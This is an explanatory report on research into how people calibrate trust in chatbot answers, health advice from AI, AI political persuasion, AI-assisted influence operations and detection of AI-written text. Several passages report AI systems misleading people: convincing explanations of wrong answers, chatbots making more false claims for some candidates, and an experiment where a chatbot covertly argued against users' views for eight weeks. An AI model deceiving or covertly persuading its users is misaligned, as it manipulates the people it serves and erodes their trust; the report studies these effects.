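Suppose a chatbot gets six of ten questions right, and a reader who doesn't know the subject is 80% confident in each answer. She expects eight to be right, so her confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Her confidence also doesn't help her decide which answers to check, because she is equally confident in all ten.

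The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

> ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

This reader's ten answers all fall into one group, so her ECE is 1 × |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.20. A perfectly calibrated reader would score zero.

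For discrimination, researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of right answers a reader would accept against the share of wrong ones, as she lowers the confidence she requires. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

> AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + half the ties) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

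Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All 24 are ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Perfect discrimination would give 1.

Other readers of the same ten answers could do well on one measure and badly on the other:

| Reader's confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% in all ten answers | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 60% in all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
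| 90% in the six right answers, 70% in the four wrong ones | 0.34 | 1 |

The reader who is 60% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which four are wrong. The reader in the last row is much too confident in the wrong answers, but she could find every error by checking the four answers she trusts least.

### Readers compared with the model

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to readers and to the models. The paper was published in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025).

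The researchers measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. On multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D so that they added up to 100%. A model that then gave its chosen letter 46% counted as 46% confident. For short trivia questions, a small version of GPT-4o first wrote an answer and then judged whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true".

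Readers saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but never the model's confidence. They then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people each did this for 40 questions, using the explanations the models wrote by default:

| Model | Model's ECE | Readers' ECE | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
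| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between readers' confidence and the model's own the **calibration gap**, and they measure it by comparing the calibration error of each. The gap was large for the two older models and small for GPT-4o. For all three, the model's probabilities were much better than readers' confidence at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination). Readers who saw the models' explanations did little better than chance at this.

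The calibration result depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many more doubtful answers than people usually see. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the 336 used in the experiment. A reader who had learned from the wider sample to be 85% confident would have looked 22 points overconfident in the experiment. This objection applies less to the discrimination result, which depends on how readers rank the answers rather than how much they trust them overall.

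### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Each explanation began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was either long, short or limited to that statement, with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while those without reasons had about nine words.

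Readers were more confident when the model said it was sure. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the answer was the same. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare ones. The experiment can't show whether the extra words or the extra claims impressed readers.

The researchers then simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence, using only the ratings where the two already matched, to estimate the effect on readers. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "sure" explanations when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" ones in between. Readers' ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.15, and their AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Both measures also improved for the other two models.

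These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. When averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the results for GPT-3.5's readers still improved, to an ECE of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65. A model told to explain why it is unsure may give reasons for doubt, which changes the content of its explanation as well as the tone. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

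Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful still don't learn which answer is better, though outside an experiment they could look elsewhere.

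How an AI expresses doubt seems to matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Readers may take the impersonal version to mean that experts disagree, rather than that the answer could be wrong.

Hedging can make people trust a chatbot more. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites an experiment in which people trusted answers more when they expressed moderate uncertainty.

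Villavicencio and colleagues tested the effect of showing people a model's uncertainty along with its text. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, four of them right and four wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a single uncertainty score, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was higher.

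None of the displays made people more accurate. The red shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and the increase was similar for right answers (83% to 89%) and wrong ones (52% to 57%). People who saw a score for each step clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches than people who saw no scores.

The scores themselves may be the problem. The researchers did not select answers with accurate scores, because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real models. The probability of a single word is also a poor guide to truth, because a model may split probability between synonyms such as "large" and "big" while assigning a high probability to a false claim.

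Even without a display, these participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, accepting 83% of the right ones and 52% of the wrong ones. They did better than the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, perhaps because they could search the web.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether difficult claims were true. People with no help were right 59% of the time, those who read an explanation by ChatGPT 74%, and those who read passages from Wikipedia 73%. Judging a claim took one minute with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

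The averages hid a large difference:

| Help | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

People who read a wrong explanation were worse at judging whether claims were true than people who read nothing. Some said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. In a separate condition, ChatGPT also had to argue that each claim was false, even when it was true. For example, it wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim that the planet has more than 13.

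Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and a larger group of 308 people. They chose yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study, and showed each participant four right and four wrong answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both:

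| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the questions were misleading. Adding explanations raised agreement with both. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so sources helped people tell them apart.

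They did so even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Many participants wrote that they rejected an answer when the sources contradicted it, but others found answers more credible just because they came with links. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If a chatbot cited irrelevant pages, as Gemini did when asked about a fictitious summit, its answers would seem just as credible, but readers could not use those pages to check them.

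Readers could also spot some errors because the explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the model said yes, then disproved its answer by giving Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and people still agreed with them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in particular answers, so agreement may have been lower because those three questions were easier. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have this clue less often.

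### Trust in health advice

People often ask chatbots about health, and the answers are hard for them to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information in the past year. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following the chatbot's advice on eating less salt.

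*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an early study, suggested that lay readers can't tell good medical advice from bad. The researchers took questions from a website where doctors reply to patients and had an older language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the model's answers for accuracy. Lay readers found even the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own.

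Polished writing may have contributed to readers' trust in the AI answers. One doctor, explaining how to tape an athlete's fingers, warned that "you can gt a tight ring that tightens as you move", while the model wrote clean sentences. Readers rated the AI answers as easier to understand, although an automatic readability score showed no difference. But the doctors' and AI answers differed in their advice as well as their prose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of polish. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so some of the trust may have been deserved.

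Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, report a more encouraging result and measure mistakes in both directions. They showed 115 people, mostly in Europe, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten contained accurate advice and five inaccurate advice. Adding up the responses gives these totals:

| | Thought it accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
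|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Inaccurate advice | 23% | 19% | 58% |

The 23% figure measures over-trust in wrong advice and the 14% figure under-trust in right advice. A warning that made people more suspicious of all advice would reduce over-trust but increase under-trust. These participants had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, perhaps because they knew something about the complaints, which were common ones. Over-trust reached 36% for one piece of inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance.

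In Denecke and Gabarron's study, a confident or tentative tone made little difference, unlike in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Participants tended to find the chatbot confident either way, so a tentative tone may be too subtle to work as a plain "I am not sure" would. The study is also a less reliable test of tone than Steyvers and colleagues' because it did not vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, everyone read the exchanges in the same order, and no clinician checked which advice was accurate.

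Under-trust is easiest to see when correct advice contradicts common sense. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 Americans accurate advice that either matched what most people expect or went against it. One patient, trying to lower her cholesterol, learned that she could eat full-fat dairy products if she cut down on carbohydrates. Another, with chest discomfort, learned that a heart attack was unlikely and she should treat acid reflux.

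People found the unexpected advice less credible, especially about the chest discomfort. They also trusted advice attributed to a nurse more than the same advice attributed to an AI, but whether the advice matched their expectations mattered about as much, and sometimes more. Doubting the advice about chest discomfort isn't necessarily a mistake, because a missed heart attack can be fatal, while an unnecessary trip to hospital takes an evening. A reader might sensibly seek a second opinion even on advice she thinks is probably right.

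### Habit and average trust

People who rely more on AI may also examine its answers less. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed participants a hospital's instructions to a patient beside a version by GPT-4o. Half the AI versions were faithful, and half contained errors that the researchers had planted in three places. In two experiments, with 338 students and 563 online workers, people trusted the faithful versions more on average, but the difference was smaller among those who said they relied heavily on AI.

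In the student experiment, each extra point on a five-point scale of dependence went with a drop of about 0.4 points in the difference in trust, also measured on a five-point scale. Dependent users had the original text and could have checked against it. The researchers measured dependence but did not assign it, so another trait, such as a dislike of close reading, could explain both the dependence and the trust.

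People can also be wrong about their own ability to judge. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 500 people, those who understood language models less were more confident about deciding when to rely on them, unless they had read about the risks. Reading about the risks lowered people's trust in AI health information but did not, on average, make them more confident about when to use it. Lower trust can bring people's confidence closer to the system's actual accuracy if they trusted it too much, but it doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

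A model's test scores don't always show how much readers should trust it. Bean, Payne and colleagues note that language models now get nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams. But *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a study of 1,298 people in Britain who had to work out what was wrong with a patient, concludes that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often left out or misstated important information, and that the models sometimes misled them. Exam questions already include the relevant symptoms, which a worried patient may not know to mention.

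### When errors become rare

Many of these experiments showed people far more errors than they would meet in everyday use. Half the answers were wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in Villavicencio and colleagues', and even the studies from 2026 mostly used models from 2024. As models become more accurate, the same level of trust can go from too high to too low. Suppose a reader is 85% confident in every answer, whichever system she uses:

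| System's accuracy | Right answers she expects in 100 | Actual right answers | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85 | 70 | 15 points too high |
| 98% | 85 | 98 | 13 points too low |

Both mistakes can waste a lot of time. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and reveals any error, while an error she misses sets her back an hour. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above one in twelve. At 85% confidence, she thinks the chance is about one in seven, so she checks everything. Checking 100 answers takes more than eight hours. It saves her 30 hours with the less accurate system but only two with the more accurate one.

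The two systems could also be one chatbot that is 98% accurate about capital cities and 70% accurate about drug doses. No single level of trust would then suit all its answers, so she would need to know which subjects it is good at.

Suppose she now learns to be 98% confident in the more accurate system. Her calibration is perfect, but she still can't tell which 2% of answers are wrong. Even a reader with some ability to spot errors faces a new difficulty. Imagine that she becomes suspicious of 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and reads 1,000 answers from each system:

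| | 70% accurate | 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 20 |
| Wrong answers she suspects | 180 | 12 |
| Right answers she suspects | 70 | 98 |
| Share of her suspicions that are correct | 72% | 11% |
| Wrong answers she misses | 120 | 8 |

She is much better off with the accurate system, because she misses only 8 errors instead of 120. But nearly nine in ten of her suspicions are now false alarms, so she may reasonably stop checking, and then she will miss all 20 errors. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to notice. If she suspects only one in five of them, she will catch only four even if she keeps checking.

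Expressions of doubt on the answers most likely to be wrong would help her most here. If 40 of the 1,000 answers included "I'm not sure", and 15 of the 20 errors were among them, she could catch those 15 by checking just those 40. If she instead checked the answers she herself suspected, she would check 110 and find 12 errors.

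## Political communication outside the laboratory

People in persuasion experiments read what an AI writes because researchers pay them to. A voter who gets a text message from a campaign can delete it. Before an AI-written argument can change her vote, someone has to produce it and get it to her, she has to read it, and it has to change her mind. The change then has to last until election day, whatever rival campaigns tell her in the meantime. AI makes some of these steps much cheaper than others:

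| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What remains scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the text | Writing, translating and adapting it to each reader | Accurate information |
| Reaching people | Holding thousands of conversations at once | Phone numbers, advertising space, editors willing to publish |
| Getting them to read it | Very little | Attention |
| Changing their minds | Finding facts and answering objections | Trust, and voters who are still undecided |
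| Making the change last | Sending reminders | Willingness to keep reading |
| Answering rivals | Writing replies | An advantage, since rivals have the same tools |

If a message has no effect on people who ignore it, a simple product gives its overall effect:

> average lasting change among everyone contacted = share who engage × change among those who engage × share of the change that lasts

Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of that effect lasts until election day. If everyone the campaign contacts talks to the chatbot, the average lasting change is 1.3 points. If only one person in fifty does, it is less than 0.03 points. An advertisement that moves its viewers by only one point, but that half the voters watch, would have about six times that effect if it faded at the same rate. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would help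 as much as doubling the share of people who talk to it, but that share has far more room to grow.

### Conversations with voters before three elections

The best-known experiments with voters before real elections are by Lin and colleagues (2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the design in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the experiments in Nature. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to stay respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its arguments to each person's stated preferences. They chose the model's candidate at random, and the conversation took about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

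The chatbots had their largest effects on people who opposed their candidate. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI, an American think tank. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. Lin and colleagues found effects of about ten points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

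These points measure preference, and a change in preference may not change a vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale that runs from Trump to Harris will still vote for Trump. Only people near the middle are likely to switch. About a third of the effect remained a month later, which suggests that people were not just agreeing with the chatbot to be polite.

The results also fit the explanation that AI persuades by supplying claims. Conversations about policy had more effect than those about personality. Lin and colleagues examined 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive.

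The researchers checked thousands of the models' statements and found that most were accurate. But in every country and with every model, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though the chatbots were instructed to keep to the facts. Vargiu and Nai take this to mean that AI persuasion can spread errors unevenly because of gaps in the models' information.

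As in the British experiments on political issues, inaccuracy does not seem to have made the chatbots in the American experiment more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot made more false claims than the other chatbot and changed opposing voters' views less, although the two chatbots argued with different voters.

### Why a paid conversation differs from a campaign

The participants had volunteered and knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia notes. This could bias the results in either direction, because volunteers may be unusually willing to listen, but people who know that someone is trying to persuade them may be on their guard. During a campaign, voters also hear from the other side, and most can avoid political messages if they want to.

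Studies that compare chatbots with advertisements tend to give the chatbot more of people's time. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In its test on immigration, some people watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, while others could talk to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. Anyone who used the full time spent at least eight times as long with the chatbot as others spent on the video. The comparison is fair as a test of what AI can do with a willing listener, but a campaign also has to find willing listeners.

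Trying to persuade people can itself put them off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them about an issue they had named. In some versions a human campaigner tried to change their opinion, and in others an AI chatbot did. People reacted worse to outreach that aimed to persuade, and worse to outreach by AI. Because they only imagined the contact, the study doesn't show how many would have hung up. But a paid experiment can't detect this effect at all, because its participants have already agreed to talk.

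Rivals can also attack the chatbot instead of its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to talk people out of a misconception about economics. It was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. A campaign that can't match a chatbot's facts may therefore be able to weaken its influence by telling voters who runs it.

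### Chatbots and advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns had chatbots about as good as the ones in these experiments. A growing number of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). They gave the chatbots approved material and could hold thousands of conversations a day. Some used them mainly to record what voters cared about, others to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to let residents block new data centres. He said he did so to make people feel that his campaign was listening.

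Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted. If the chatbot had a 4-point effect on everyone who replied, the average change among all targeted voters would be about 0.07 points, before any of the effect faded.

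The figure would be easier to interpret with a comparison. People ignore most campaign texts, and if 1% of the same voters had replied to a volunteer's messages, the chatbot would have been a success. The few who stayed also spent an hour with the chatbot, which is a long time to give a campaign's messages and far longer than Lin and colleagues' participants spent.

Campaigns spent much more on AI-generated advertisements, at least $187 million by the count that Tadepalli cites. He reports that the campaigns themselves admitted these were not very effective. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but viewers still can't ask them questions or get answers to their objections, so the poor results are weak evidence about persuasion by conversation.

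### Letters and news articles

Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early model, had written the rest. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails than for the students' emails.

A legislator's reply doesn't mean that the email changed her mind. The greater danger may be that she misjudges what her constituents think, because one person with a language model can now send her fifty different letters in a morning. Genuine letters written with AI help can mislead her too, because the help makes the writers' opinions seem more extreme than they are.

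Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on about 186,000 articles from American newspapers and estimated that AI had written all or part of roughly 9% of them. AI text is therefore reaching newspaper readers, but the estimate doesn't show whether it affects their politics.

### False journalists and a false research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published in October after the company banned the accounts involved, describes two operations, one of which targeted editors. In that operation, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. Outlets around the world published almost 100 of these articles, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Middle East Monitor, a British site,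 ran at least 21 by four of the invented journalists. Not every article needed an editor's approval, since one of the seven also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can publish without staff review.

Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the same operators used AI to write social media comments, which drew little attention. AI helped write both the articles and the comments, so prose quality is unlikely to explain the difference in attention. The articles had an author's name and the audience of an established site, while the comments came from strangers.

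Polish probably helped the articles get published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print, which would have been much harder a few years ago. An editor who takes fluent English as a sign of a professional journalist is using the old rule about effort. Persuasion experiments don't measure this effect because they deliver every text to readers.

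The Russian operation depended less on AI writing. Its operators set up the Social Research Center, supposedly a research group on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to make fake leaked documents.

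One of those reports described what OpenAI considers the widest-reaching influence operation it has found. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The schools acted because they thought an official body had asked them to. A well-written letter might help create that belief but could hardly do so alone.

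Operators can also borrow the names of real experts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that in August 2026 OpenAI banned pro-Russian accounts that had promoted an Israel-based think tank whose research carried the names of academics who had not written it. The evidence in all these cases concerns how far the material spread, and nobody measured whether it changed readers' opinions. The operators' own claims of success are also unreliable, since OpenAI found that the Russians had taken credit for events they did not cause.

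### Has laboratory persuasion carried over?

Tadepalli thinks persuasion by AI has not swayed elections. If it had, he argues, there should have been a late swing towards the party that used it most, and polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from 2024, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

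The lack of success stories is informative, because campaigns and the firms that sell to them have strong reasons to publicise one. The polls are weaker evidence. A party may advertise more because it is losing, and polls taken while the advertisements were running would already include their effect. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, so a four-point polling error would hide an effect of normal size. The polls are evidence against a very large effect of AI advertising, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none. The Peruvian case shows that an operation using AI can now reach national politics, though AI prose contributed little to it.

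Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but argues that getting someone's attention and changing a view they already hold are harder than producing a persuasive message. The costs he cites support this. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That is a saving of 25% to 52%. If writing were the main expense, the saving would be close to 100%, because an AI can write a message for a fraction of a cent. The smaller saving would still matter to a campaign, which could persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many on the same budget.

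The main objection to the sceptics is that nobody has measured the effect well. Linch (2026) also concludes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory, but considers its persuasive ability much less well understood than its ability in mathematics or computer security.

The effect of these conversations on votes is hard to measure when few people reply. Suppose a campaign texts a random half of its voters, 1.7% of them reply, and the conversation changes the votes of 4 in every 100 who do. The two halves would then differ by about 0.07 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the campaign would need to know how more than eight million people in each half had voted. If it instead waited for people to reply before randomly assigning them to a persuasive or neutral conversation,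 it would need only about 2,450 people in each group, or about 290,000 texts at the same reply rate. This design would measure the effect only on people who reply, and the reply rate would give their share of the voters texted.

### When voters start the conversation

A chatbot already has the attention of voters who consult it, but so far few do so about elections. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also cite the political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of questions put to ChatGPT and Grok, which found that 5% to 18% were political. Most of these asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer asked for judgements, such as whom to vote for. Even these percentages could amount to a great many conversations,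 and a company that wanted to influence its users would not have to buy their attention.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

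| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation changed attitudes about as much as the laboratory results would suggest, so the participants were not unusually hard to persuade. Hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 1,050 people, too few to reliably distinguish a one-point change from no change.

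Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. This is the sceptics' strongest evidence, since it compares the two kinds of exposure directly. But it covers only one policy, and the chatbot could argue about it only when users brought it up. Someone who spent eight weeks using it to plan meals and fix spreadsheets may never have mentioned the policy. The small effect could therefore mean that hidden arguments are weak, or that users rarely saw them. Either way, the result would disappoint a company hoping to shift opinion on that policy. A chatbot would have many more chances to persuade users on a subject they raise every day, such as the cost of living, though they would also have more chances to notice what it was doing.

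### Effects without persuasion

AI can also affect an election without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates, because a voter who gets the wrong date or polling address may lose her vote. Bode and Groome report an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who found that chatbots and Google's AI summaries answered most questions about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible, with about 92% to 95% accuracy. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If 80 of every 1,000 adults asked one such question each, four to six of them would get a wrong answer. Some of those errors would be harmless, but voters have little reason to doubt a clear, confident answer about polling hours.

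People may also lose confidence in elections because they think much of what they see is fake. Labarre and Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,003 American adults around the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 in a second survey. In both surveys, people who said they more often came across campaign material they suspected was synthetic had less confidence in the election results.

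This correlation could arise in several ways. Seeing apparent fakes may make people doubt the result. People who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that a video or leaflet is fake. A third factor, such as spending hours a day on political social media, may increase both suspicion and distrust. Each survey questioned people only once, so neither can show which came first. Party loyalty may also matter. The University at Albany (2026) describes research by Seulki Lee-Geiller on how voters' views of AI in campaigns and of the election's fairness depend on which party they believe is using AI.

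The surveys also measured suspicion rather than exposure. These may be only weakly related, since readers of scientific abstracts and of arguments about the war in Ukraine could barely tell AI text from human text, if at all. If suspicion does reduce confidence, it could do so even in a campaign that used no AI, and well-meant warnings about AI fakes might reduce confidence further. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same genuine campaign material, telling a random half that some of it might be synthetic, and asking both halves how much they trust the vote count.

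## Labels, warnings and other remedies

A reader who believes a polished falsehood usually lacks some piece of information. She may not know that a machine wrote the text, that machines make things up, or that a particular claim has no support. Each common remedy supplies one of these facts and leaves her to work out the rest:

| Remedy | What it tells the reader | What she still has to work out |
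|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | An AI wrote this text | Whether the text is true |
| General warning | AI text can be wrong | Whether this text is wrong |
| Correction | This text is wrong, and why | Nothing, if the correction is right |
| Evidence display | Which claims have sources | Whether the sources support them |
| Training to recognise AI text | What AI text looks like | Whether the text is true |

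Corrections do best in this comparison, but someone has to check each text before writing one.

### Who can recognise AI text

Without labels, readers often can't tell whether a text was written by AI. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) report six experiments in which 4,600 people read job, dating and home-rental profiles, some written by people and others by language models. In the three main experiments, readers identified the source correctly only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

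The readers tended to agree with each other because they relied on the same misleading clues. For example, they took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in the human profiles. The researchers then selected AI profiles with the features that readers associated with people. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

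Those models are older than ChatGPT, but most readers have done little better since. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic extracts and 64% of human ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 people could not distinguish AI news from human news, but this was a weak test because AI had written about 98% of the items, leaving very few human ones for comparison.

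People who often write with AI are much better at recognising it. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half of them written by AI. The four who never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also 52% of the human ones, and they were confident in their answers. The five who often used them flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones. When these five voted on 300 articles, the majority was wrong about only one. Five people are a small sample, and they did not always recognise text from new models. One of them recognised only 17% of the articles by a newer model, and none when the articles were also written to sound human. But *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) also suggests that an informed reader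 can do well, since one correctly judged 108 of 120 introductions to scientific papers.

Software can now identify most text that is entirely AI-written. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models who had written each of 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram each identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none.

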